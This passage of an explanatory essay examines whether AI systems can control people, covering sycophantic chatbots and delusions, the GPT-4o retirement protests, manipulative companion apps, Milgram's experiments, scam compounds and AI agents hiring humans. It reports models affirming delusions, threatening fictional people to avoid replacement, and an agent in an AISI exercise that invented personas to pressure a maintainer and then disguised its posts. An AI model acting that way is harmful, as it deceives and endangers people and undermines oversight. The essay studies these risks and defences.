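Records of ordinary use cover people whom the trials leave out, including those who are ill, lonely or in crisis and talk to a chatbot for months about their health or marriage. But nobody randomly assigned these people to use a chatbot, so it is much harder to tell how the chatbot affected them.

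### How researchers searched 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

To protect users' privacy, the researchers had language models read the conversations. A small model first discarded those with little bearing on the question, such as requests for help with code. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the others from "none" to "severe" for disempowerment potential, which is the risk, judged from a conversation's text, that an AI is distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Finally, a model grouped similar conversations and wrote a summary of each group. Anthropic published these rates for severe cases:

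| What the AI might distort | What counted as severe | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information | 1 in 1,300 conversations |
| Value judgements | The user systematically left moral judgements to Claude | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user handed over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each type were much more common, occurring in between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one type, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

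Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 severe cases a day in the first category. These are conversations rather than people, and someone with an elaborate conspiracy theory may well come back to it every day.

The ratings are also imprecise. On a test set, more than 95% of Opus's ratings fell within one level of a human's. By that measure, a "severe" rating would count as agreement even if the human chose "moderate". If Opus wrongly rated one conversation in 2,600 as severe, half of the reported cases of severely distorted beliefs would be false alarms. But the first model wrongly discarded just over a tenth of the relevant conversations, which would make the reported rates too low.

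Potential is also different from actual harm. Suppose Maria asks Claude whether her manager is bullying her, and Claude says he clearly is. Opus might give that conversation a high rating even if the manager really is a bully, or if Maria forgets the answer. She might also believe Claude, resign the next morning and never mention resigning to Claude, and the researchers would then have no record of the harm.

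### Users who acted and regretted it

About 1 in 2,100 conversations contained signs that a user had adopted a false belief, and about 1 in 5,600 contained signs that a user had acted against their own values. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something may not go back and tell the chatbot.

In one group of about 50 conversations, users had come to believe in elaborate plots, such as secret surveillance by the police. Some ended relationships, sent hostile messages or prepared public announcements, and most kept believing in the plots. In another group of about 50 conversations, users had sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on. Many regretted it immediately. The summary includes remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition", but the quotations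 in these summaries are illustrative and may not be anyone's exact words.

Users who sent these messages came closer to acting against their own judgement than anyone in the petition trials. But they had already decided to deal with a partner or relative, and they asked Claude what to write. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgement while Claude went along with it. The company has an obvious interest in that description, but the summaries mostly support it. Users repeatedly asked questions such as "what should I do" and seldom challenged the answers. Those who regretted a message straight away were evidently judging for themselves again.

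A dishonest operator could still easily steer someone who asks a chatbot what to do before every decision. Sharma and colleagues looked separately for users who treated Claude as an authority above themselves, and found severe cases in about 1 in 3,900 conversations. Some users called Claude "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. A few were probably role-playing, since the summaries mention it. Opus also flagged people who had made Claude call them master. Users most often treated Claude as an expert or mentor, much as they might treat a good doctor.

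The researchers analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share fell below average when the text showed that the user had acted against their values, but stayed high when the user had adopted a false belief, presumably because they didn't know it was false.

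This matters because companies use people's preferences to train their models. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also found, in experiments on real personal conflicts, that people wanted to keep using an AI that agreed with them too readily. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic uses to score answers during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged disempowering answers.

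From late 2024 to late 2025, disempowerment potential became more common in the conversations that users rated. The researchers couldn't tell whether Claude had changed, whether people had become more willing to confide in it, or whether different people were leaving ratings.

### Delusions that grow during heavy use

A delusion is a fixed belief that a person won't give up despite contrary evidence. Since 2025, journalists and psychiatrists have described people whose delusions appeared or grew during weeks or months of intensive chatbot use. The press calls this "AI psychosis". *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) reports that most cases start with everyday use. The person then mentions an unusual idea, the chatbot affirms it, and the idea gradually becomes more elaborate. These people typically have delusions without the hallucinations or disordered thinking that often occur in psychosis, so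 some researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions".

Much of the early evidence came from the press. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) cites a review that found 17 possible cases in media reports, none of them clinically confirmed. Research was still limited in 2026. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* included seven articles on the subject. Six were conceptual, and the seventh tested chatbots on invented scenarios.

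*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 reports that people had sent to the Human Line Project, a support group, between August 2025 and February 2026. Ninety-five came from people describing harm they had experienced themselves, and 90 came from others, such as relatives and partners. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions. The most common theme in those 102 was that the AI was conscious (47 cases). Fifty-eight people had grandiose beliefs, such as having a special mission or having made a great discovery.

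The reported consequences were often severe. Of the 185 reports, 57% mentioned social isolation, 33% the breakdown of a relationship and 17% the loss of a job. Four relatives or friends reported a suicide. But nobody checked the reports against medical records, and many were short. The two clinicians who read each report initially agreed only 71% of the time on whether it described delusions.

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), Stanford researchers collected the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, 391,562 messages in total. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, meaning excessively agreeable or flattering, according to Stanford University's page on the study. In some conversations the chatbot encouraged self-harm or violent thoughts. One participant died by suicide after a conversation turned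 "dark and harmful", according to a researcher quoted by Stanford University (2026). Chat logs are much better evidence than memories, but logs from 19 people who came forward because they had been harmed can't show how chatbots usually behave.

No study seems to have measured how common these delusions are in the population. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* cites one of the few systematic searches for cases, which reviewed a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. The search probably missed some possible cases, because psychiatrists who don't ask about chatbots will often have nothing to write down. But the 38 also include patients with harms other than delusions, and a patient or doctor who blames a chatbot could be wrong.

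### Prior illness, lost sleep and drugs

Many of these people might have become ill anyway. Carlbring and Andersson (2025) point out in *AI psychosis is not a new threat* that people with psychosis have long worked books, films and new technologies into their delusions. Someone who once thought the television was sending him messages might now think the same of ChatGPT.

Of the reports that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 32% mentioned a previous mental illness and 6% a previous psychotic disorder. The first figure is probably too low, because the form for relatives and friends didn't ask about earlier diagnoses. Among people describing harm they had experienced themselves, 55% reported an earlier diagnosis. But most of those diagnoses were for conditions other than psychosis, and 45% of all reports suggested a mental illness had appeared for the first time.

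Sleep loss and drugs are also plausible causes. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) describes a 26-year-old woman who came to believe she could digitally resurrect her dead sibling through a chatbot. She had recently been short of sleep for 36 hours and had resumed taking a stimulant. A 41-year-old man who developed delusions about AI had a history of drug-induced psychosis, had been taking hormones and was barely sleeping. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), doctors attributed the illness of a man in his thirties to drugs, but his chatbot also supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice.

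It is hard to separate these causes from the chatbot's effects, because people can talk to a chatbot all night. If someone stays up until five every morning discussing a cosmic mission, the lost sleep may be how the chatbot harmed him. But mania often keeps people awake, so he may have opened the chatbot because he couldn't sleep. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's vulnerabilities interact with a chatbot's sycophancy and errors. This seems more likely than chatbots making healthy people psychotic or having no effect, but the paper calls the mechanism provisional.

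### A chatbot that agrees and a chatbot that directs

A chatbot can strengthen a user's belief by agreeing with it, even if the chatbot wasn't the source of the belief. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had told a companion chatbot that he was an assassin, and it had replied admiringly. An Asia Times article presents his case as a warning about mistaking a chatbot's automatic agreement for confirmation from another person. The chatbot's approval may have made him more determined, which is serious, but it would probably have been just as encouraging about a harmless plan, such as training for a marathon.

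In *Playing with the dials of belief* (*AI & Society*, 2026), Morrin, Nicholls and colleagues consider how chatbot behaviours that developers can turn up or down, including memory, warmth and agreement, could affect what people believe. The three could plausibly work together. A chatbot that remembers a user's theory from last week can pick it up where the user left off, a warm one makes the user want to come back, and an agreeable one gives the user little reason to doubt the theory.

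Making a chatbot more flattering and agreeable would be a clumsy way to control anyone, because it would reinforce whatever each user already tends to believe. If 1,000 people talked to the same flattering chatbot, one might decide that he was a prophet and another that her neighbours were spying on her. Someone who wanted all of them to do the same thing, such as steal a file, would have to make the chatbot disagree with most of them.

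In a few cases, however, chatbots have reportedly told people what to do. *Lost in Delusion* lists the case of a man who believed he was living in a simulation. His chatbot advised him to stop his prescribed medication, take more ketamine and cut off everyone he knew. Another chatbot told a woman's son to stop his medication and described his parents as dangerous. This is terrible advice for someone who is ill, and turning users against other people resembles the isolation that interrogators used on prisoners. But the published summaries don't indicate that the chatbots went on to use these people for anything, and they are too short to show whether the users had suggested the ideas first.

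### The campaigns to save GPT-4o

The best-known case of people acting in a model's favour is the movement to save GPT-4o, which had been the standard model in ChatGPT for more than a year. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 and removed it for most users. People protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and some grieved as if a friend had died. Within days OpenAI restored the model for paying customers.

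On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still hundreds of thousands of people. The percentage may also understate the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because most free users no longer had access. A petition to bring the model back had 21,900 signatures, according to GovTech's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?* (2026). The #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would last and of giving too little notice. OpenAI retired the model on schedule.

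Attachment was only one of the reasons people gave. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) read 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users were also angry that OpenAI had taken away their choice, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from 381 accounts, and people may exaggerate their grief in public. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and also found complaints about the replacement's quality and how OpenAI had handled the change.

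None of this shows that GPT-4o chose the protesters' goal. OpenAI set off the protests by removing the model, and people were defending something they liked. Others did the same in the #SaveTikTok campaign, although TikTok can't hold a conversation with its users. But Lai and Wu studied public posts, so they couldn't see whether GPT-4o had encouraged any of the protesters in private. It could easily have helped some of them write their posts.

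Users' emotional bond with a model may still give it some protection against retirement, even if the model did not plan this. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) describes one researcher's warning that a model trained to be emotionally responsive can lead its users to oppose its retirement. Training a model on what people like may produce one that they will fight to keep. In August 2025, users' protests changed OpenAI's decision to retire a model, at least for a while. A company that found a dangerous fault in a popular model could face the same pressure not to withdraw it.

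Companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner, seem to create stronger bonds. One of them, Replika, removed erotic role-play in 2023, and many users felt that their partner had died. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a study of Reddit posts in which Replika users expressed more sadness and loss after that change than ChatGPT users did after the switch to GPT-5. In a second study, Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology or brand the researchers asked about, though less than a pet.

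### Users who try to keep a chatbot alive or spread its words

Sharma and colleagues found that some users kept "memory files" to recreate the same romantic partner in each new conversation with Claude. Lai cites research reporting that when the companion app Soulmate shut down, some users tried to "reincarnate" their companion on a different service.

In 2025, people also posted text online that they said their chatbot had asked them to share. Some posts were manifestos about AI consciousness, and others were instructions for reproducing the chatbot's persona in another model. These may be the closest known cases to a model recruiting people to act for it. But the evidence seems to consist mostly of users' own posts, which rarely include the preceding weeks of conversation. There is no reliable count of how many people did this, or how many did it because a chatbot asked.

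A chatbot could produce such a request without having a goal, just as a chain letter gets people to copy it without having one. If someone asks a chatbot every night whether it is conscious and afraid of deletion, it may well answer with a plea for help, because stories about AI are full of such pleas. Researchers would need complete chat logs to find out who first raised the subject. They could also check whether the same model makes similar requests of people who never mention consciousness. If it did, and the requests consistently served the same goal, that would be much stronger evidence that the goal came from the model.

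### Companion apps that discourage goodbyes

The companies behind companion apps generally benefit when people keep chatting. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested how several of these apps, including Replika and Character.ai, respond when a user tries to leave. The researchers had a GPT model play the user. After the companion's fourth reply, they sent an ordinary goodbye, such as "I think I'll log off now", and recorded the answer.

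The manipulative answers fell into six types. In one, called emotional neglect, the companion implies that the user will hurt it by leaving. This manipulates the user by exploiting their sympathy.

Unlike most of the chatbots in this section, the companion pushes against what the user has just said they want to do. It also asks for very little, since someone who feels guilty may chat for another few minutes and can then close the app. This test used simulated users, so it shows what the companions wrote but not how people would react. It also can't show whether anyone designed the apps to do this. A company could have written the tactic into the companion's instructions, or a model could have picked it up by imitating how people talk to someone they don't want to lose.

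A lonely person who hears such a message every night might be affected more than someone trying the app for the first time. They might also tire of it and quit the app for good.

### Rare harms and the question of cause

Observation is much better than a trial at finding rare harms because it can cover far more people. ChatGPT has about 900 million users a week, so if it seriously harmed one in 100,000 of them, that would be about 9,000 people. Even a self-selected collection of reports could then include dozens of real cases.

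With so many users, though, there will also be many coincidences. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis for the first time each year, whether or not they use a chatbot. That would include about 180,000 ChatGPT users a year. Some of them would tell ChatGPT about their delusions, and their families would find the conversations afterwards.

To show that chatbots cause additional cases of psychosis, researchers would have to compare heavy users with otherwise similar people who use chatbots less. They would also need to know whether the heavy use or the psychosis came first, because people in the early stages of psychosis often withdraw from friends and may turn to a chatbot for company.

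Changes to a model might offer a better test. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering. Researchers with access to hospital records could check whether more ChatGPT users became ill while that version was in use. We can't tell this from the reports that Morrin and colleagues collected. Most of the harms in those reports began between April and September 2025, but the support group only started collecting reports that August, and people may have been more likely to report something recent.

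## Getting people to serve through pay, threats and deception

Most obedience doesn't require changing anyone's mind. A cleaner can think her employer is a fool and still clean his offices, and a shopkeeper can hate the gang that takes a share of his earnings and still pay every month. People can get others to do things by paying them, threatening them, lying to them, giving them orders or controlling the place where they live. AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending messages or payments, have begun to use some of these methods. There seems to be no documented case of an agent keeping anyone working for a goal of its own.

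### What the controller has to keep supplying

Brainwashing would be valuable, if it worked, because the controller could walk away afterwards. Every other method has a running cost.

| Method | Why the person complies | What the controller must keep supplying | What usually happens when it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | The act is worth the money | Money, or a believable promise of it | The person stops, or works for someone else |
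| Threats | Refusing looks worse than complying | A believable danger and some way of checking up | The person stops and may go to the police |
| Deception | The act seems to serve the person's own aims | Lies that hold up when the person asks questions | The person stops and may try to undo the damage |
| Authority | Someone else seems to have the right to decide | Clear instructions from whoever seems to be in charge | The person goes back to deciding for themselves |
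| Environmental control | Complying is the easiest way to get through the day | Guards, housing, food and constant watch | The person leaves if they can |
| Brainwashing (alleged) | The person's own loyalties favour the controller | Nothing | The person would carry on, but nobody has shown a reliable way to achieve this |

A threat or a lie can take very little money or effort to maintain, and it can keep working for as long as nobody checks whether it is true. A man who believes that a stranger has embarrassing photographs of him may keep paying for years, even if the stranger deleted them long ago.

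The controller may also need the person to act only once. If Maria sells the confidential file for $5,000, the buyer has it even if she would never sell another. The buyer also has proof that she took a bribe, and can threaten to show it to her employer unless she hands over the next file for free. Criminals often combine methods like this, so it can be hard to tell which one made the person comply.

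### Milgram's obedience experiments

The best-known evidence on authority comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram, who ran 23 versions of an experiment in 1961 and 1962, mostly at Yale University. He told volunteers they were helping with a study of memory. Each volunteer tested a "learner" on word pairs and gave him what seemed to be an electric shock for every wrong answer, rising in steps to 450 volts. The learner was an actor, who in most versions protested and then screamed. If volunteers hesitated, the experimenter told them to go on.

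*Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions of Milgram's experiment and found that 323 of 740 volunteers (43.6%) continued to 450 volts. The rate varied greatly with the set-up.

| Version | Continued to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Someone else gives the shocks while the volunteer reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Learner in the next room mentions heart trouble | 26 of 40 |
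| Learner in the next room protests, without mentioning heart trouble at the start | 25 of 40 |
| Learner sits in the same room | 16 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves recorded instructions | 15 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves and tells the volunteer to carry on alone | 9 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to continue | 4 of 20 |
| Learner is a friend or relative | 3 of 20 |
| Two other supposed volunteers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
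| Volunteer chooses the voltage | 1 of 40 |

Small differences in this table mean little. When Milgram repeated the heart-trouble version with different actors, 20 of 40 volunteers went to the end instead of 26.

The large differences show that authority depends heavily on someone continuing to exercise it. Haslam and colleagues found that the strongest influence was whether the experimenter told people to raise the voltage. When he let them choose, almost nobody went to 450 volts, so most of them evidently didn't want to hurt the learner. Obedience was also much lower when he left the room. An AI system giving orders through a screen would resemble the recorded instructions, although it could answer questions. The volunteers had also met the experimenter before he left, so the result is only a rough guide to how people would treat a machine.

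### Why the volunteers continued

Many of Milgram's volunteers trembled, sweated and stuttered, and some tried to help the learner by stressing the correct answers, according to FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*. They seem to have disliked what they were doing and done it anyway, although Milgram thought that people who obey an authority stop feeling responsible for what they do.

Some of Milgram's volunteers probably doubted that the shocks were real. Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz listened to 91 interviews that the experimenter recorded straight after the sessions. *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous* (Jarrett, 2017) reports that 72% of the 46 obedient volunteers said at some point that the learner hadn't really come to harm. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan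 and colleagues, 2019) uses an unpublished analysis by Milgram's assistant and reports that in 18 of the 23 versions of the experiment, volunteers who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than the rest.

Participants in Milgram's experiments who went up to 450 volts despite a man's screams had good reason to say afterwards that they never believed the shocks were real. Researchers who reanalysed Milgram's data concluded in Scientific American that disbelief does not explain the obedience.

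Experiments with real shocks avoid much of this problem. The neuroscientist Emilie Caspar's research includes experiments in which people obey orders to give someone else such shocks. In *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority*, she writes that only 27 of the roughly 800 volunteers she had tested disobeyed her orders. But like the students in Sydney, her volunteers could trust the researchers to keep everyone safe.

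The experimenter doesn't seem to have argued people into it. David Kaposi, who studied recordings of 140 sessions, found that the experimenter's arguments failed badly and tended to make volunteers leave at once, according to Medical Xpress (2021). The polite phrase "please continue" was far more important. (The experimenter may have argued mainly with people who were already about to leave.)

Kaposi and David Sumeghy later analysed 136 recordings to see whether volunteers followed the rules of the supposed memory test. Petrova (2026), in *Audio tapes reveal mass rule-breaking in Milgram's obedience experiments*, reports that obedient volunteers broke the rules in 48.4% of their shock sequences, while those who eventually refused broke them in 30.6% of theirs before stopping. The most common violation among the obedient volunteers was reading the next question aloud while the learner was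 screaming. Someone who cared about the research would presumably have waited until the learner could hear the question. But the recordings can't show what the volunteers were thinking, and they may have rushed because they were upset.

Lönnqvist (2026), in *Manufacturing Pessimism*, argues that Milgram designed and edited his work to tell a story of blind obedience, for example in a teaching film that played down resistance. This is a fair criticism of the usual account, since more than half of the volunteers in the combined versions refused at some point. The experiments still show that plain instructions can get many people to do something distressing within a single session, but not that anyone would have kept obeying the following week.

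### Forced labour in scam compounds

Unlike Milgram's volunteers, who could walk out, workers in South-East Asia's scam compounds are locked up by criminals and forced to defraud strangers online, often with fake investments or romances. *A Wicked Problem* (2026), a report by the UN human rights office (OHCHR), cites estimates of at least 300,000 workers from 66 countries. Recruiters lied to most of them about the job or the conditions.

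Survivors described how the operators control workers. The operators take away a new arrival's passport, often by claiming they need it for a visa, and then produce a contract. A man from Bangladesh had to agree to work for 18 months and make $200,000 for the company. Workers spend 16 to 19 hours a day at their desks, behind locked gates and under constant watch. A Thai survivor had a target of $9,500 a day. When workers miss their targets, the operators may add to their debts, withhold food, beat them or hold them in water for hours. The operators also torture workers during video calls so that their families will pay a ransom.

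Much of this matches Biderman's list of what captors did to airmen in Korea, including petty rules such as penalties for yawning. But the survivors' accounts are about quotas and punishments, and there is little sign that the operators try to convince anyone that fraud is right. The operators want money, and workers can make it for them even while despising them.

The work also takes some skill, because a worker has to keep a suspicious stranger talking and invent believable answers. Frightened and exhausted people can still do this, but the CIA's drugs would have made it much harder.

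Most of the survivors evidently never came to accept the work. Some people died trying to escape, and others paid thousands of dollars to get out. Afterwards many felt ashamed and said that what they had done was "nothing to be proud of". OHCHR interviewed only 19 survivors, though it also drew on statements from several dozen others. People who came to enjoy the work or became managers would be unlikely to give interviews, and survivors who face criminal charges have a reason to stress that they were unwilling.

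People kept working for reasons besides confinement. Some had known they would be committing fraud, and most received at least part of their wages.

The scam compounds come closer to lasting control than any of the experiments do. People held there do what the operators tell them to for months, against their own judgement. But this requires walls, armed guards and officials who ignore what is happening. There is no sign in the survivors' accounts that they kept defrauding people for the operators once they were free.

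People run these operations with help from AI systems. According to OHCHR, criminals use AI to write scripts in many languages and to impersonate people with fake video. They also use it to search social media for people with money or job troubles to target with false job offers.

### AI agents that hire people

An AI system with access to money can pay people to do physical work. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents advertise jobs and pay people to do them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) reports that more than 776,000 people had signed up by July, by the platform's own count.

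Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 job adverts that were publicly visible on 20 February. The median offer was $25 per worker. Ninety-nine adverts came through channels meant for software, but people can also use those channels and software can use the ordinary website, so nobody knows exactly how many of the employers were AI agents.

Some of the jobs were odd but apparently harmless. An account named "Claude" offered $10 for photographs of a glacier with the location attached, and another offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, saying, "I need a body." A third advertised for someone to deliver an item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. The Decoder describes an AI called "Symbient" that offered $100 for holding up a sign in public. Other adverts were more troubling. Several were for opening large numbers of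 online accounts, and one offered $60 an hour for posing as another person in job interviews.

Workers had filled less than 3% of the 12,049 places on offer. One of the two researchers applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed it and sent proof, but was never accepted or paid. Whoever posted the advert gained a follower without paying. They probably couldn't do this to the same worker many times, because the worker would stop believing the promise of pay.

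An agent on RentAHuman usually works for a company or for the developer who connected it, according to JURIST. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes the arrangement as a pyramid in which a user gives an agent a task and the agent passes parts of it to paid workers. The company behind the site says in its Y Combinator profile that it is also trying out a laundromat managed by AI.

An agent could also hire people without its user's knowledge. Mehta and Deshkumar found seven adverts from an account that seemed to belong to a coding assistant, and the programmer using it may not have known about them. But the researchers couldn't rule out that a person had written them. Even if the assistant acted alone, it was probably trying to finish work its user had given it.

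### A worker who doesn't know whom he serves

Suppose someone wants to steal a prototype from Maria's firm and leaves the arrangements to an AI agent. The agent offers Daniel $25 to photograph the entrance of her building, claiming in the advert that the photos are for a guide to wheelchair access. It pays another person to pick up a parcel and drop it off across town. Both jobs are legal and take less than an hour, and neither worker knows about the other.

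Nobody has brainwashed Daniel. He has the same beliefs as before, feels no loyalty to the agent and may assume that a charity hired him. He wouldn't have taken the photographs if he had known what they were for, so the agent got him to act against his own judgement by hiding their purpose. But it has no control over him afterwards. If he reads about the theft, he can take the advert and the messages to the police.

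Daniel might be unable to find out who he was working for. Each advert on RentAHuman has a label that is supposed to show what kind of user posted it, but Mehta and Deshkumar found that the label was "human" on 300 of the 303 adverts, including all 99 posted through the software channels.

Dividing up the work also takes away most people's reason to refuse. In Milgram's experiment, 37 of 40 volunteers carried on when they only had to read out the questions, even though they could hear the learner. Daniel doesn't hear or see anything that would trouble him.

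The agent doesn't need Daniel in particular, either. If one in 20 people who see the advert would take the job, and each decides independently, the chance that at least one of 100 readers will take it is over 99% (1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.994). So if a crime can be split into small jobs that anyone could do, the agent can get it done without controlling any particular person.

### Threats and false identities

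Language models can also write threats. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models sometimes threatened fictional people to avoid being replaced. The researchers had designed the situations to leave the models few other ways to reach their goals. Because the people were fictional, the tests show that a model may attempt coercion, but not whether anyone would give in. A real target could call the police or ignore the message.

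In July 2026, an AI agent tried to deceive a real person during a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was running with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations on the internet, across ten of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. Maintainers check changes before accepting them, so the agent invented several people and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless.

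AISI had told the agent to solve the exercise, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The institute had deliberately given it internet access and switched off the developer's filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, faulty instructions also led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the rules. AISI can't yet say how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. The institute has found no resulting harm.

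The agent was trying to get a single approval from the maintainer, so this wasn't an attempt at lasting control. But it chose to deceive, and it kept trying after its first attempt met resistance. AISI says in several cases the attempts failed only narrowly, because people were alert.

### Defences against pay, threats and lies

Learning to resist clever arguments would do little to help Daniel or someone in a locked compound, because Daniel never heard an argument he needed to reject, and most of the people in the compounds already know the work is wrong.

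Daniel needs to know who is paying him. A marketplace could check the identity of whoever funds an agent, tell workers when software has posted a job, and keep records of every payment. Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple rules for spotting suspicious adverts, which flagged 52 of the 303 with only one false alarm. But they wrote the rules after studying those same adverts, so the rules would probably do worse on new ones. An advert for photographs of a doorway also wouldn't contain any suspicious words. Payment records might help more there, because they could show that one account had paid for both the photographs and the parcel. But cryptocurrency payments, which Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* says the site uses, could make the payer harder to trace.

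People can guard against deception by checking the thing itself as well as the person vouching for it. The maintainer could examine the code, whatever the invented people said about it. A firm could also require two employees to approve anything risky. Milgram's results suggest that a second approver could also help employees resist authority, since only 4 of 40 volunteers went to the end when two others refused. But an agent that can invent several people can also invent the second approver, so the firm would have to confirm that both approvers are real.

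People under threat need someone they can tell without getting into trouble. If Maria could report the first bribe and keep her job, the buyer would have much less to threaten her with.

The main defence for people in the compounds is being able to leave, which takes a passport, a phone, money and somewhere safe to go. Operators warn workers that the police will arrest them if they get out. According to OHCHR, many who do get out face detention, fines or criminal charges. In June 2025, two South-East Asian regional bodies launched a guideline against punishing trafficked people for crimes their captors forced them to commit. If the police still arrest escaped workers, the operators' warnings will be true, and fewer people will risk leaving.

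## Whether more capable systems could do what today's cannot

Future language models will probably persuade people better than today's do, but there is little evidence that better persuasion alone would give anyone lasting control over most of the people they targeted. A more serious possibility is that a system could do without such control by finding the few people who are unusually receptive, or by spending months working on one person in an important job. Nobody has tested either approach properly, so the arguments on both sides rely partly on guesses.

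### What people mean by superpersuasion

Superpersuasion is a hypothetical ability to persuade people far better than the best humans can. Some writers use the term for anything an AI system might do to get its way, including bribery, blackmail, hypnosis and drugs. Others use it only for talk, and find the idea absurd because they picture a speech that makes the listener agree as if by magic.

Two people can agree on the facts and still give different answers about whether an AI system could get Maria to hand over a confidential file. One says yes, because the system could pay off her mortgage or threaten her brother. The other says no, because no argument would persuade her. Both could accept that money and threats often work and that arguments for betraying an employer usually don't.

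Sceptics and believers in superpersuasion might also have different standards for success. Sceptics sometimes take the term to mean persuading anyone of anything, though few people claim this is possible. Believers may only mean that a system could reliably do what a great salesman or cult leader does some of the time.

Once people agree on a definition, much of the dispute disappears. They can still disagree about how much a speaker far more capable than any human, with plenty of time, could influence someone through talk alone, including lies.

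### The case for a ceiling

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made a much-quoted argument that persuasion has a limit. He said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, that not even the greatest intelligence in the universe could "construct 10 words that will make me kill myself", because "Words don't work that way." Caplan doesn't dismiss AI in general, and had recently changed his mind about what language models could do after GPT-4 got an A on an exam where GPT-3 had got a D.

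Caplan is almost certainly right about ten words, but the claim that no words could ever do it is much broader. In the same interview, he said a psychologically normal person would find it very hard to follow a biased news source for years without absorbing its views, and he called this "some kind of brainwashing". So he seems to accept that long exposure can change people in ways a sentence can't. Relatives and researchers have reported several suicides among heavy chatbot users, although nobody knows whether those people would have died anyway.

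A broader case for a ceiling rests on what listeners can do. They can walk away, distrust the speaker or ask someone else.

People may not want to end a conversation with an AI, even though they easily can. In Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison with expert persuaders, conversations lasted about 6.5 exchanges with the AI and 4.7 with the coached debaters. When the researchers slowed the AI to a debater's writing speed, people still stayed for 6.4. Someone who uses a chatbot for work every day also can't avoid it as easily as they could avoid a stranger at the door.

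Distrust has been a weak defence so far. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. But those messages required very little of people, who may become much more suspicious when a chatbot asks them to break the law.

Asking someone else is probably the best of the three defences. The prisoners in isolation cells couldn't do this. A friend who hears about the file could tell Maria that she is being used, though this works less well if the friend asks the same chatbot for its opinion.

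Another argument for a ceiling is that good persuaders differ little in ability. Pooling their groups of persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that individual ability within a group had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, which would put roughly 95% of persuaders within 1.4 points of their group's average. This small spread suggests that the limit depends mostly on the listener. If a rare genius could talk people into almost anything, we might expect at least a few persuaders to do far better than the rest.

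However, the AI did better than every human persuader in the same experiments, so human ability isn't the upper limit. The researchers also tested only people who were willing to type to strangers for money, so they may have missed exceptionally persuasive people, such as those who found religions.

Some believers in superpersuasion base their argument on rare, gifted persuaders. A preacher wins over one kind of person and a salesman another, so a system that could imitate all such people might win over almost everybody. But charismatic leaders also depend on their circumstances. A preacher who fills a stadium has an audience that chose to come, and the crowd helps persuade its members, so a system that copied his words might not get the same result.

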